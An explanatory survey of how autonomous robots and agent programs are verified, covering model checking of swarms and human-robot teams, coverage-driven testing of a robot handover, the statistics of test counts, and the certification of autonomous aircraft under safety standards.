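The general result is easy to confirm by hand, because one robot can go west while all the others go east together. Kouvaros and Lomuscio describe this run for three robots and say they used α = 2. That is probably a slip, because a pair of robots counts as connected only if α = 1. The result doesn't measure how often the swarm loses a robot. A swarm of 40 could fail the property even if it almost never lost one.

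Lomuscio and Pirovano extend the approach to probabilities. Their method can show, for example, that a robot's chance of reaching some state within five steps is at most 0.3 in a swarm of any size. The method can also finish without an answer, because the over-approximation may give a higher probability than any real swarm has.

Other properties hold only once a swarm is large enough. *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) gives a procedure that finds a size above which a given property always holds, or shows that no such size exists. Unlike a cut-off, this threshold applies to one property and implies nothing about smaller swarms.

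The work closest to industrial practice is *Verifying Behaviour of Swarms of Autonomous Cyber Physical Systems*, which describes two projects with UK innovation funding, on large swarms of simple robots and small groups of autonomous sea vessels. The researchers verified each machine's design in Simulink and Stateflow, which are common engineering tools, and then used those machines' specifications to verify the swarm.

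### Estimating a probability from samples

*Statistical model checking* runs a model many times at random and counts how often the property holds. To be at least 1 − δ confident that the estimate is within ε of the model's true probability, it is enough to run

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / 2ε²

independent simulations. An error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence takes 18,445 runs. This number doesn't depend on how many states the model has, so the method can handle swarms that are too large for an exhaustive search. Gainer, Dixon and Hustadt, in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Ant-Based Positionless Swarming* (2016), use both exhaustive and statistical checking for a swarm of flying vehicles that searches for a target at an unknown location. Herd, Luck and colleagues (2015), in *Approximate verification of swarm-based systems*, also propose approximate verification for swarms, with safety-critical uses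 in mind.

Sampling needs many runs to estimate the probability of a rare failure. If a grasp fails with probability 0.001, an estimate with an error of 0.01 is useless, and reducing the error to 0.0001 would take about 184 million runs by the same formula.

Sampling also needs a fixed rule for every choice. In the aisle example, simulating a robot that always drives would give a collision probability of about 0.04 and miss the scheduler that reaches 0.09. The error bound covers only the randomness of the samples. If the gripper succeeds with probability 0.9 in the model but 0.8 in reality, more runs bring the estimated failure probability closer to 0.001, even though the real robot fails eight times as often as that.

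## How are systems that include people verified?

To verify a team of people and robots, researchers write a model of the person and check it together with the robot. Engineers can test a gripper to estimate how often it slips, and a model checker can run the program that controls it, but a person has no such program. People also skip steps, get tired, and act on what they believe about the machine, so some requirements are about those beliefs. For example, a requirement might be that a nurse who steps in front of a robot never wrongly believes it has stopped.

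### A handover in which both sides wait

Suppose a robot offers a person a cup, and each follows one rule:

- The robot opens its fingers when it believes the person is pulling.
- The person pulls when they believe the robot's fingers are opening.

Each rule is a sensible way to avoid dropping the cup. Together they allow the following run.

1. The robot holds out the cup.
2. The person puts a hand around it without pulling.
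3. The robot's force sensor registers no pull, so the robot keeps its grip. The person feels no loosening, so they keep waiting.
4. Nothing has changed, so step 3 repeats forever.

The safety property □ ¬dropped is true of this run. So is □(pulling → ◇ released), which a verifier might check on the robot alone. The property that exposes the fault involves both parties:

□(offered → ◇ taken)

A model checker would report the loop at step 3 as a counterexample. Assuming fairness wouldn't help, because neither rule's condition ever becomes true.

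Making the robot let go after five seconds would end the wait, but it would violate □ ¬dropped if the person had taken their hand away. A better repair is for the robot to ask the person to pull, and to put the cup on a table if nobody has pulled after three requests. The requirement becomes □(offered → ◇(taken ∨ on_table)), which doesn't depend on the person's cooperation.

### A language for modelling work

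Brahms is a language for simulating how people and machines work together. Maarten Sierhuis devised it, and NASA's Ames Research Center developed it further. *A Formal Semantics for Brahms*, by Stocker, Sierhuis and colleagues, gave the language its first formal rules of execution in 2011.

Brahms agents resemble BDI agents, but their activities take time. Brahms also separates facts, which are true in the modelled world, from each agent's beliefs, which may be wrong. A *workframe* is a guarded plan whose body contains activities and belief changes. A *thoughtframe* only changes beliefs and takes no time. While a workframe is active, the agent can detect certain facts and may suspend or abandon its work in response.

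Stocker and colleagues work through a model of two students, Alex and Bob. Alex starts with a hunger level of 15 and studies in the library as long as it is below 20. Each time a clock announces a new hour, a thoughtframe raises his hunger by 3. After two announcements it is 21, so the guard on studying is false. He messages Bob, goes to a restaurant and waits for him there. The simulator works out when the next activity will end and moves the shared clock to that moment instead of stepping through every second.

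NASA also used Brahms to build software that works alongside people. Its researchers observed the flight controllers who transfer files to and from the International Space Station, modelled their work, and turned the model into an agent. By 2011 the agent was due to take over all the routine tasks, about 80% of the workload. Stocker and colleagues say that the developers wanted formal verification because they no longer had time to test every case after each extension.

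### Home care and a stalled aircraft

*Verifying Brahms Human-Robot Teamwork Models* (Stocker, Dennis and colleagues, 2012) describes a translator from Brahms to Promela, the input language of Spin, as a first step towards verifying systems that include people. The test case was a home with an elderly person, a helper robot, a software agent for the house and a human carer. The robot and the house agent remind the elderly person of things and help with daily activities, and call the carer if they can't help. Stocker and colleagues verified ten properties of this team.

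*A Synergistic and Extensible Framework for Multi-Agent System Verification* (Hunter, Raimondi and colleagues, 2013) checked the same ten properties by running a Brahms simulator inside Java PathFinder. When an agent has, say, a 70% chance of adopting a belief, the simulator decides by drawing a whole number from 1 to 99. Java PathFinder would normally explore all 99 results, but Hunter and colleagues made it explore only the two outcomes that matter. Generating the state graph took 54 seconds and checking all ten properties in Spin took 2 more, while the earlier method took five minutes on the same computer.

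Durations are harder to reduce because an activity may last any number of seconds between a minimum and a maximum, and trying them all can cause a state explosion. The tool has an option to try only the shortest, median and longest durations, but this can miss errors. For example, if a carer takes 10 to 20 minutes to arrive and the robot can't open the door between minutes 12 and 14, the tool would test arrivals only at 10, 15 and 20 minutes and miss the failure.

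Hunter and colleagues also modelled Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice made its airspeed readings unreliable. In their model, the pilot can estimate the speed by other means if two sensors disagree, and pushes the nose down when they believe the aircraft is close to a stall. The tool explored 28,648 states in two and a half minutes and verified that the modelled pilot always recovers in time. Hunter and colleagues take the result as support for the view that pilot error caused the crash, rather than the weather or the hardware.

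I would put less weight on it than that, one might say, if the question is why the crew failed.

The model pilot detects every approaching stall, so the check shows that a pilot who recognises the danger can recover. The check can't explain why a real crew might miss the danger. Hunter and colleagues planned to vary the pilot's actions to find the conditions that lead to a crash.

### The Care-O-bot and the doorbell

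The Care-O-bot is a commercial robot assistant with an arm, a tray and a synthetic voice. One works in a suburban house at the University of Hertfordshire, where more than 50 sensors detect things such as an open fridge door or an occupied sofa. The robot's high-level decisions come from 31 rules in a database. For example, if its tray is raised and empty, the robot turns its light yellow, lowers the tray and turns the light white.

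Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2014), in *Formal Verification of an Autonomous Personal Robotic Assistant*, rewrote these rules as Brahms workframes and checked them with Spin. The modelled person could watch television, go to the kitchen or living room, send the robot to either room, or do nothing. Four properties held:

- If the robot believes the person has told it to go to the kitchen, it eventually believes it is there.
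- The same is true of the sofa.
- If someone is on the sofa with the television on, the robot eventually goes there and offers to watch too.
- At 5 p.m., the robot eventually believes that the person's medicine is due.

The last property doesn't specify that the robot tells the person. The first two contain a belief about a belief, **B**(robot, **B**(person, go_kitchen)), which AJPF can't express. The Brahms translator handles such nested beliefs by storing a separate record of what each agent believes about the person's beliefs.

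To make the person more realistic, Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2016), in *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification*, used sensor records of someone who had lived in the house for about four and a half days. They checked slightly revised versions of the four properties with each of these models:

| Model of the person | States | Time per property |
|---|---|---|
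| Six options, as before | 302,160 to 576,317 | 10 to 18 s |
| The first 21 hours of the records, replayed exactly | 45,272 to 114,501 | 3 to 8 s |
| Free choice among 26 activities | 1.1 to 1.3 million | under 2 min |
| Free choice among 133 combinations of activities, such as sitting at the table, eating and taking medicine | 4.2 to 4.6 million | over 14 min |

Every property held in every model. But the 133 combinations came from one person's records, so the last model excludes anything that person didn't do. The researchers also assumed that the sensors were always accurate and that every agent believed whatever was true. The robot therefore couldn't misunderstand the person, and modeling beliefs about beliefs is most useful for finding that kind of error.

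A different change to the model had a much larger effect. In *The fridge door is open*, Dixon, Webster and colleagues translated the rules by hand for the model checker NuSMV. They let sensor readings change at any moment and included the robot's priorities and interruptions, which the first study had left out. Four of the seven properties they checked failed.

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If the fridge is open and the robot hasn't reported it, the robot eventually goes to the living room and reports it | False |
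| The same, if the robot has already selected this behaviour | True |
| If the person sends the robot to the kitchen, it eventually gets there | False |
| The same, if the robot also selects this behaviour at some point | False |
| If the sofa is occupied, the television is on and an hour has passed, the robot eventually offers to watch | False |
| If the robot starts to raise its tray, the tray eventually goes up and the robot then records this | True |
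| An unreported open fridge immediately interrupts a trip to the kitchen, unless the tray is moving | True |

Answering the doorbell has a higher priority than reporting the fridge, so the robot may never make the report. Once the robot has selected the report, nothing can interrupt it. A trip to the kitchen has a lower priority and can be interrupted even after it has started. In the new model, Dixon and colleagues could not prove any of the four properties from the 2014 study.

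Some of these failures may be harmless. If somebody closes the fridge while the robot is at the front door, there is nothing left to report, but the run still violates the first property. The priorities deserve more attention for medicine, because both the doorbell and the fridge can interrupt the 5 p.m. reminder. A designer may want that order for a short interruption, but should then check that the robot always returns to the reminder.

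### Generating human errors

The person in the handover example makes no mistakes. To include mistakes, a verifier can start from a description of the correct task and vary it automatically. *Generating phenotypical erroneous human behavior to evaluate human-automation interaction using model checking* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, 2012) does this using the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel's classification of errors. At each point, the modelled person may omit an action, repeat one, jump to a different part of the task or do something that doesn't belong there. The model checker then combines these errors with every behaviour of the machine.

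In the repaired handover, the person should take hold of the cup, wait for the request and pull. If they don't pull, the cup ends up on the table. If they brush against the cup before holding it, the force sensor may register a pull, making the robot drop it. The repair fixed the deadlock but left this fault, which the designer could remove by requiring a steady pull for half a second.

If a person can perform, omit or repeat each step of a ten-step task, the task has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible versions. Allowing at most one error reduces this to 21, and allowing at most two reduces it to 201. But a low limit can exclude realistic mistakes. A technician who wrongly believes a robot is switched off may carry out a whole maintenance routine beside it, which would count as many separate errors. Bolton and Bass, in *Generating Erroneous Human Behavior from Strategic Knowledge in Task Models*, address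 this kind of problem by generating errors from misapplied knowledge about how to carry out a task, so one misjudgement can account for a long sequence of wrong actions.

Bolton and colleagues' 2012 case study examined a radiation therapy machine. The checker found a potential problem caused by a generated human error, and a design change prevented the problem. *A formal method for assessing the impact of task-based erroneous human behavior* (Bolton, Houser and Molinaro, 2019) reports that a later version of the approach found known and previously unknown system failures.

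### Fatigue and inattention

Error generation shows that a mistake can cause harm, but not how likely the mistake is. To account for likelihood, researchers add probabilities to the model of the person. *A Learning Based Optimal Human Robot Collaboration with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (2017) models a person's fatigue as a few levels. Each action leaves the person at the same level with some probability and otherwise moves them up one. A second model represents the person's trust in the robots. Combining these with models of the robot and the task gives only 486 states, so a computer can easily search for a good division of work. The combined model scores plans better when they give the person work while fresh and rest when tired.

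As with the gripper, the results depend heavily on the probabilities. Suppose there are three levels of fatigue and each action leaves the person's level unchanged with probability 0.9. Someone who starts fresh has a 26% chance of reaching the highest level within ten actions. If the true probability of staying at the same level is 0.8, the chance is 62%.

*Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) uses hybrid automata to include a patient's fatigue in its model of a robot's mission, then analyses the model by statistical model checking. A developer can use such a model to compare a fast plan with one that lets the patient rest.

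The model of the handover can include inattention in the same way. If a fresh person misses each of the robot's requests with probability 0.1 and a tired person with probability 0.4, the chance of missing all three is 0.1% for the fresh person and 6.4% for the tired one. Like the calculation for repeated grasps, this assumes independence, which fails if the person is asleep and so misses all three.

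### Is a crude model of a person good enough?

One objection to all this work is that no model of a person is complete. Someone may leave the house, invite a friend or hang a coat on the robot, and no list of activities will include everything a person might do. A proof that a robot works well with the modelled person may therefore be weak evidence that it will work well with real people.

The objection is much weaker when a check finds a fault. One person waiting politely is enough to cause the handover deadlock, and a doorbell is enough to cause the Care-O-bot's failures. We can accept that these things happen without a theory of psychology. The designer can examine the counterexample, judge whether a real person might behave that way, and change the machine if so.

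Successful checks are harder to interpret. Some safety properties hold in an unstructured model, where the person can do anything, but few teamwork requirements do, because a person who does nothing can prevent almost any joint task from finishing. The verifier then has to assume some cooperation, and the Air France model shows how much that assumption can hide.

*Plenty to FRET About* (2026), which develops formal requirements for a robot that helps people dress, points out that an existing set of requirement patterns for mobile robots doesn't explicitly include the human team member. It also describes work on assistive dressing that uses runtime monitoring to adjust the robot's behaviour, which reduces the need to predict what the person will do.

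Researchers can also compare a model's predictions with what people and robots do. Webster and colleagues suggest observing the real Care-O-bot over the 21 hours covered by their replayed records and checking whether the four properties held in the house. Any failure would mean that the model was wrong, but if all four properties held, that would be evidence about only one occupant on one day.

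## How much can testing in simulation show?

If tests could cover everything an agent program might do, proofs about it would be unnecessary. Winikoff and Cranefield examined whether such coverage is possible for BDI programs by counting paths, where a path is one complete sequence of successful and failed actions. They define a program as easy to test if a reasonably small set of tests covers every path.

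### Counting the paths

One of their examples has three layers of goals, and every goal has two plans. A plan in the bottom layer is a single action. Every other plan has two subgoals, with one action before them, one between them and one after them. The whole program contains 62 actions, and a run without failures executes 13 of them.

The number of paths follows from two rules. Suppose each of a goal's two plans can succeed in s ways and fail in f ways. The agent tries either plan first, then the other if the first fails, so the goal can succeed in 2(s + fs) ways and fail in 2f² ways. Suppose also that each of a plan's two subgoals can succeed in S ways and fail in F ways. The plan succeeds only if both subgoals do, which gives S² ways. It can fail at any of its three actions or two subgoals, which gives 1 + (F + S)(1 + S) ways. Applying these rules from the bottom layer upwards gives the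 following counts.

| Part of the program | Successful paths | Failed paths |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom plan | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom goal | 4 | 2 |
| Middle plan | 16 | 31 |
| Middle goal | 1,024 | 1,922 |
| Top plan | 1,048,576 | 3,019,651 |
| Top goal | 6,332,669,231,104 | about 18 trillion |

Without failure recovery, the same program has only 128 successful paths and 614 failed ones. With recovery, testing every path at one minute per test would take about 47 million years.

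The number of paths remains very large even when those with implausibly many failures are excluded. In a larger program with 363 actions, Winikoff and Cranefield counted about 10⁴⁸ successful paths in which at most a tenth of the actions fail. Because real programs are less regular than these examples, they also analysed a business workflow that Daimler had built with BDI agents. It had 57 goals and, on their most conservative assumption about its plans, about a trillion successful paths.

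Recovery still makes the agent more reliable. In a program with three layers, three plans per goal and three subgoals per plan, where each action fails 5% of the time, recovery cuts the probability of overall failure from 72% to 0.81%. But it also makes failures harder to find by testing. Most paths through the 62-action program end in failure, yet a tester who only runs such a program will rarely see a failure.

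### Covering every branch instead

A tester can require only that every branch of the program, rather than every path, occurs in at least one test. *BDI Agent Testability Revisited* (Winikoff, 2017) uses this criterion, called *all edges*. The 62-action program then needs only 141 tests, and the 363-action program needs 6,391. Turning off failure recovery no longer changes the number of tests much.

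By this criterion, BDI programs are only somewhat harder to test than conventional ones. A conventional program with 62 statements needs at most 62 tests if it has no exception handling, and at most 122 if it has a typical amount. At one of the four program sizes Winikoff compared, the conventional program could need more tests than the BDI program.

Tests that cover every branch can still miss faults that depend on a combination of branches. Suppose a robot can approach a shelf from the left or the right, and then reach for a box with its left or right arm. Two tests cover every branch: left approach with left arm, and right approach with right arm. If the right arm hits the shelf after a left approach, neither test reveals it. With ten such choices in a row, two tests can still cover every branch, but there are 1,024 paths. Winikoff describes covering all edges as a minimal requirement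 and notes arguments for covering all paths when behaviour depends on history, as it does in agent programs.

### A method from chip design

Since nobody can run every test, engineers need a way to choose tests and to measure what they have missed. Chip designers have the same problem, because a chip contains many blocks that are active at once. Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues (2015), in *Coverage-Driven Verification*, adapted one of their methods to robots that work with people. The method uses four programs:

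- The *test generator* produces a sequence of events, such as a person giving a voice command and then looking away.
- The *driver* turns each event into signals and movements in the simulator.
- The *checker* contains a monitor for each requirement and reports any violation.
- The *coverage collector* records what the tests have exercised.

Engineers look for gaps in coverage, generate tests aimed at them, and repeat. A gap may also mean that the robot's code has a bug, that a requirement is badly worded, or that the simulator can't produce the situation. Araiza-Illan and colleagues expect people to keep making most of these judgements because deciding which of these is the cause is hard to automate.

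Coverage has several meanings. *Code coverage* is the share of the program's statements that the tests have executed. *Requirement coverage* is the share of requirements that the tests have exercised. For example, a rule about what the robot does when someone pulls on an object is uncovered until a test includes a pull. *Situation coverage* is the share of situations on a list that have occurred in the tests. The list might contain every combination of what the person does and how the robot responds. Full coverage of one kind does not imply full coverage of another, or that the program is correct.

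### Handing an object to a person

Araiza-Illan and colleagues applied the method to BERT2, a robot with a humanoid torso and two arms, in a task where it hands an object to a person. When the person activates it by voice, the robot picks up the object, holds it out and waits for a second voice command. It then checks three sensor readings, which indicate whether the person is looking at the object, has a hand near it and is pulling on it. It should release the object only if all three are positive.

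The tests control the simulated person, and the robot's real control code responds. The generator first chooses a sequence of actions and then fills in the details. For instance, "looks at the object" becomes a head position and angle drawn at random from a permitted range.

*Systematic and Realistic Testing in Simulation of Control Code for Robots* (Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues, 2015) compares three ways of choosing the sequence of actions. Random tests combine actions in any order, so the person often ignores the procedure. Constrained tests are random except that the person always activates the robot. For model-based tests, the researchers described the handover as a set of timed automata and used the model checker Uppaal to find runs in which a given requirement applies. They kept the person's part of each run as a test.

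The table shows some of the results. Each entry is the number of tests that violated the requirement, out of those in which the checker could apply it.

| Requirement | 100 random tests | 100 constrained tests | 4 model-based tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the object if all three readings are positive | Never applied | Never applied | 0 of 2 |
| Don't close the gripper when the person's hand is close | 2 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 4 |
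| Keep the robot's hand below 250 mm per second | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 4 of 4 |
| If the robot hits the person, its hand is below 250 mm per second | Never applied | Never applied | 1 of 1 |

The four model-based tests applied all 11 of the study's requirements, while the 200 other tests never reached the code that releases the object. To reach that code, a simulated person acting at random has to give two voice commands at the right times and then look, reach and pull together. In 66 of a separate set of 100 random tests, the robot timed out waiting for a voice command.

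That set covered only 7 of the 20 situations that should be possible if the code is correct. The researchers then used Uppaal to aim tests at the missing situations and ran each resulting sequence 20 times with different details. Because the robot still rarely timed out while reading its sensors, they shortened the time limits and ran more tests. Together, the 440 tests covered all 20 situations and produced none of the 13 combinations that correct code should prevent.

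Random tests were still useful because only they made the gripper close near the person's hand, which happens when someone reaches in at the wrong time. The automata described a person who follows the procedure, so tests generated from them would be unlikely to include this mistake.

The collision is harder to interpret. The researchers had not designed any test to cause it, and the automata contained no distances or speeds. If a collision had been equally likely in all 204 tests, there would have been about a 2% chance that the only one happened in one of the four model-based tests. This suggests that people are more likely to get hit when they follow the procedure, perhaps because they stand closer, but one collision can't establish that.

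### An agent program as the test person

The simulated person can also be an agent program. *Model-Based Testing, Using Belief-Desire-Intentions Agents, of Control Code for Robots* (2016) does this for a person and a robot who build a table together. Running the agents produces a sequence of actions that the simulator can use as a test. A tester can generate different tests by changing the person's beliefs. For example, a simulated person who believes they are bored might walk off before the robot has finished. Such a test is unusual but has a reason behind it, unlike a random sequence of actions.

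Someone still has to choose which beliefs to change. Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder (2016), in *Intelligent Agent-Based Stimulation for Testing Robotic Software in Human-Robot Interactions*, automated this choice with reinforcement learning, which repeats choices that have earned a high reward. Their reward depended on coverage, and they report that the method explored the agent models effectively without human help. A generator trained this way learns to reach new parts of the code or new situations, which isn't quite the same as learning to find faults. If a fault causes a collision only at a certain speed, a test at a safe speed may earn the same reward as one that exposes the fault.

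*Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software* compares BDI agents with timed automata on a manufacturing task and a home care task, with random tests as a baseline. The BDI agents were easier to write, took less computation and had more predictable running times. Running an agent produces a test directly, without searching the model's states, but only a completed search can show that a situation never occurs in the model.

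### How many successful tests are enough?

Coverage doesn't tell us how often a robot will fail. We can estimate that from test results if the tests are independent and resemble real use. If a robot fails with probability p in each run, the probability that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support the claim that p is below 0.001 with 95% confidence, we need enough runs that a robot with p = 0.001 would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

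0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

This requires n = 2,995. More generally, n successful runs support a claim that the failure rate is below about 3/n, so a claim of less than one failure in a million runs needs about three million successful runs. If one run fails, the claim of 1 in 1,000 needs about 4,700 runs in total. If engineers change the program to remove a fault, they strictly have to start again, because the earlier runs tested a different program.

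Small sets of tests therefore provide little evidence about failure rates, even if their coverage is excellent. Four successful runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%. Even this bound doesn't apply to the handover tests, because the researchers chose them to reach particular requirements.

### Why chosen tests give the wrong rate

Suppose the person reaches in too early in 1% of real handovers, and the robot fails in 10% of those handovers and in no others. Its true failure rate is 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001. If the simulated person always follows the procedure, 3,000 tests will all succeed. The calculation above would then support a failure rate below 0.001 only for people who follow the procedure. More tests of the same kind would lower that bound but still wouldn't test what happens when someone reaches in too early.

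If the person instead reaches in early in half the tests, the robot fails in 5% of all tests, which is 50 times the true rate. The fault then appears after 20 tests on average instead of 1,000, but the proportion of failures no longer measures the risk in use. The same is true when the generator uses coverage results to choose the next tests, because it favours whatever the earlier tests missed.

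Engineers can correct for this by testing each kind of situation separately and weighting the results by how often each occurs. They can use the same calculation in scenario-based testing of automated vehicles, with scenarios such as another car cutting in. They still need to test common situations, however. Ordinary handovers, which make up 99% of the total, would still need about 3,000 successful runs to support an overall failure rate near 1 in 1,000.

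The saving is much larger if other evidence covers the ordinary cases. If a proof established that the robot never fails when people follow the procedure, 29 successful tests with early reaching would be enough to support a failure rate below 10% in that situation, and therefore below 0.1% overall. The result depends on the proof's assumptions and on the estimate that people reach in early 1% of the time. If the true figure is 5%, the same tests support only an overall rate below 0.5%.

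### From the simulator to the robot

These calculations apply only to the simulated robot unless the simulator matches the real one. In the handover simulator, the person was a floating head and hand, so the tests couldn't show whether the robot would hit someone's elbow. The first handover study also assumed perfect sensors. Some faults found in simulation should still occur in the real robot. The simulated robot exceeded the speed limit in every test because its code didn't limit how fast it moved, and a better model of the person wouldn't change that.

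Engineers can test a simulator by running the same tests on the real robot and comparing the outcomes. Suppose 100 representative tests give the same outcome in both. By the earlier calculation, the simulator could still be wrong in up to about 3% of cases. If 3,000 simulated runs then all succeed, the failure rate in simulation could be up to about 0.1%, so the real robot's failure rate could be up to about 3.1%. Reducing the bound on the simulator's error rate to 0.1% would take about 3,000 physical tests, which would be enough to estimate the robot's failure rate without the simulator.

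Physical tests are more useful for finding where a simulator or a model is wrong. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016) combines model checking, simulation and trials with the real BERT2 robot on the handover task. When the results disagree, the researchers look for the cause, correct the model, simulator or experiment, and compare again.

A simulated robot and the real one might behave differently under the rule that the robot releases the object when all three readings are positive. BERT2 detects a pull from small changes in the position of its fingers. If a person pulls too gently to move them, the real robot keeps its grip, while a simulated robot with perfect sensors lets go. Both robots satisfy the rule, because it refers only to the readings. The engineers would need to add missed pulls to the model and the simulator, and add a requirement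 that the robot releases the object when someone really pulls.

Agreement among all three methods is stronger evidence than any one of them provides, but all three can miss the same problem. In the physical version of the handover, for example, an operator relayed each of the person's voice commands to the robot by pressing a key, so even perfect agreement would be no evidence that the robot can understand speech.

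## Can an autonomous system be certified under existing safety standards?

Even with proofs, simulation results and trials, a developer may need permission to use a robot in public. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines three terms for this process. *Regulations* are rules that an authority sets to ensure safe design and operation. *Standards* are documents, usually written by panels of experts, that explain how to show compliance. *Certification* is an independent body's decision that a system complies. Fisher and colleagues call certification a legal assessment, not a scientific one, so strong technical evidence helps only if the regulator has a way to accept it.

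An authority such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the US, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) or the UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) decides whether to certify an aircraft. European regulators approve car models before sale, while in the US manufacturers declare that their own cars comply and the regulator can order a recall later. Most safety standards aren't laws. For example, aviation authorities accept DO-178C as one way to show that software is safe enough, but an applicant may propose another.

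### What the main standards require

DO-178C (2011) covers software on aircraft. Engineers assign the software a level based on the worst effect its failure could have, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). The developer traces every requirement to more detailed requirements and then to code, and checks that all the code serves some requirement. Tests must cover the requirements, and the developer measures how much of the code's structure the tests exercise.

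At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, every decision must also come out both true and false. Level A adds that each condition must affect its decision independently. Suppose an aircraft should start an avoidance manoeuvre if there is an intruder and it is airborne, or if a pilot commands it. Four tests are enough:

| Intruder | Airborne | Pilot's command | Manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
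| yes | yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | no | no |
| yes | no | no | no |
| no | yes | yes | yes |

For each condition, two of these tests differ only in that condition and have different outcomes. Testing every combination would take eight.

The supplement DO-333 lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis. The method must be sound, and the developer must justify its assumptions. Because a proof doesn't execute the code, the developer also needs a substitute for structural coverage, including evidence that the set of requirements is complete and the code does nothing unintended. The developer must still run some tests on the target computer. If a tool replaces a check that people would otherwise make, the developer may have to *qualify* the tool by showing that it is reliable enough for that role.

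IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic safety systems. It applies to safety functions, such as stopping a machine when someone opens its guard, and gives each an integrity level from 1 to 4. For a function in continuous use, level 4 means less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. The level also determines which software techniques the standard recommends. It recommends formal methods most strongly at level 4, and at levels 2 to 4 it advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults.

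ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to cars. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation occurs, and how easily the driver or others could prevent the harm. The combined rating runs from A to D. A potentially fatal steering error in a common situation gets level B if at least 99% of drivers could correct it, but level D if most could not. Removing the driver can therefore raise the level even if the steering system is unchanged.

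Both standards mainly concern malfunctions. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a camera works as designed but the software doesn't recognise an overturned lorry. Engineers look for conditions that trigger such hazards, reduce the risk from those they find, and test for conditions they haven't thought of.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a safety standard for autonomous products. It requires an *assurance case*, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard lists topics the argument must address but sets no minimum number of test miles. An independent assessor reviews the assurance case.

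### How well does an agent program fit?

A BDI program is well suited to the traceability that DO-178C requires. For example, the warehouse robot's first plan, which sends it to the dock when its battery is low, corresponds directly to a requirement. An interpreter that always takes the first applicable plan behaves the same way whenever it receives the same percepts at the same times, so engineers can repeat a test exactly.

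The program's stored beliefs and plans also help explain its actions. Fisher and colleagues argue that certification sometimes has to consider why a system acted. A car may break the speed limit because it has stored the wrong limit, or because it believes that speeding is the only way to avoid an accident. The first case calls for correcting the stored limit, while in the second, whether speeding is acceptable depends on whether the law allows an exception.

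Structural coverage fits less well because the same interpreter executes every plan, so tests could cover all the interpreter's code and leave most of the plans untested. A regulator would have to count the plans and their guards as part of the software to be covered. Java interpreters also allocate memory while they run, which makes their timing hard to bound, so an aircraft would probably need a different interpreter from the one in the published studies.

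The larger difficulty is the environment. Under DO-178C, engineers derive software requirements from a separate analysis of the whole aircraft and check the code against them. They can list nearly all the relevant conditions for a fuel gauge, but nobody can list everything a car might meet in a city. A model checker can cover every combination of an agent's percepts, but it can't show that those percepts capture everything that matters on the road.

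Engineers used a deductive method, B, to prove parts of the safety-critical software for the driverless trains on line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in 1998. The trains run in tunnels, with doors along the platform edges to keep people off the track, so the designers could describe the surroundings much more fully than a car's designers can.

Open environments also make it harder to remove the human operator. In Fisher and colleagues' scale of autonomy, a person must be ready to intervene immediately under "partial autonomy" and on request under "conditional autonomy", so engineers can leave some unforeseen situations to that person. Under "high autonomy", the operator may leave, so the system must respond adequately on its own to everything that happens within its operating conditions. Fisher and colleagues found that most standards contain little or nothing about autonomy and uncertainty.

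### An unmanned aircraft and the Rules of the Air

Regulators normally certify aircraft and license pilots separately. If software makes the pilot's decisions, the manufacturer has to show that those decisions are safe too. British guidance in 2010 required unmanned aircraft to be as safe as manned ones, behave equivalently, and need no special treatment from other airspace users.

In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (2014), Webster, Cameron and colleagues tested how verification could contribute to certification. They wrote a GWENDOLEN agent, the Executive, that takes a simulated aircraft from its parking place through take-off, cruise and landing. The agent requests information from seven subsystems in turn, including the fuel sensor, route planner and air traffic control link. This keeps it from receiving too much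 information at once and reduces the number of states to check.

They formalised seven of Britain's Rules of the Air and checked the agent with AJPF.

| Rule | Property of the agent |
|---|---|
| Turn right if another aircraft approaches head-on | If it believes there is an intruder, it eventually believes it is in its emergency avoidance phase |
| Do everything possible to avoid a collision, even with clearance from air traffic control | The same |
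| Don't fly dangerously close to other aircraft | The same |
| Don't taxi without permission | It believes it is taxiing only if it believes it has clearance, and likewise for lining up and taking off |
| Stay 500 feet from people, vehicles and structures | If it is airborne and receives a proximity alert, it eventually believes it is in its avoidance phase |
| Stay 1,000 feet above obstacles in towns | The same, with a different alert |
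| Don't leave for a controlled airfield that you can't contact by radio if the forecast there is bad | If it believes these conditions hold, it stays parked forever |

These properties don't fully capture the rules. The first omits turning right, which depends on the route planner and flight controls, and sets no deadline for reacting. The weather property is stricter than its rule, because an aircraft that waited for fog to clear before leaving would obey the rule but violate the property.

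Most of the other properties came from interviews with experts about *airmanship*, the conduct expected of a competent pilot beyond the written rules. For example, the agent had to check its fuel before taxiing, cruising and approaching an airfield, and change its route if part of the airspace closed. It also had to stop pursuing its mission once the mission was complete, which nobody would need to write down for a human pilot.

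Checking the 500-foot rule required a second environment model because the agent received only an alert, not a distance. Webster and colleagues built one with the positions, speeds and headings of two aircraft flying straight at each other. AJPF confirmed that the aircraft stayed at least 500 feet apart for about 1,000 sensor ranges, from 16,700 to 20,000 feet.

A more detailed flight simulator showed that this model was too optimistic. With a sensor range of 20,000 feet, the aircraft's closest approach was 820 feet in the simulator but 1,129 feet in the model, which assumed instantaneous turns. Adding a realistic turn rate reduced the model's figure to 929 feet, and the rule still held at every sensor range. If the remaining difference of 109 feet were the same in another scenario, a separation of 550 feet in the model would correspond to an illegal 441 feet in the simulator.

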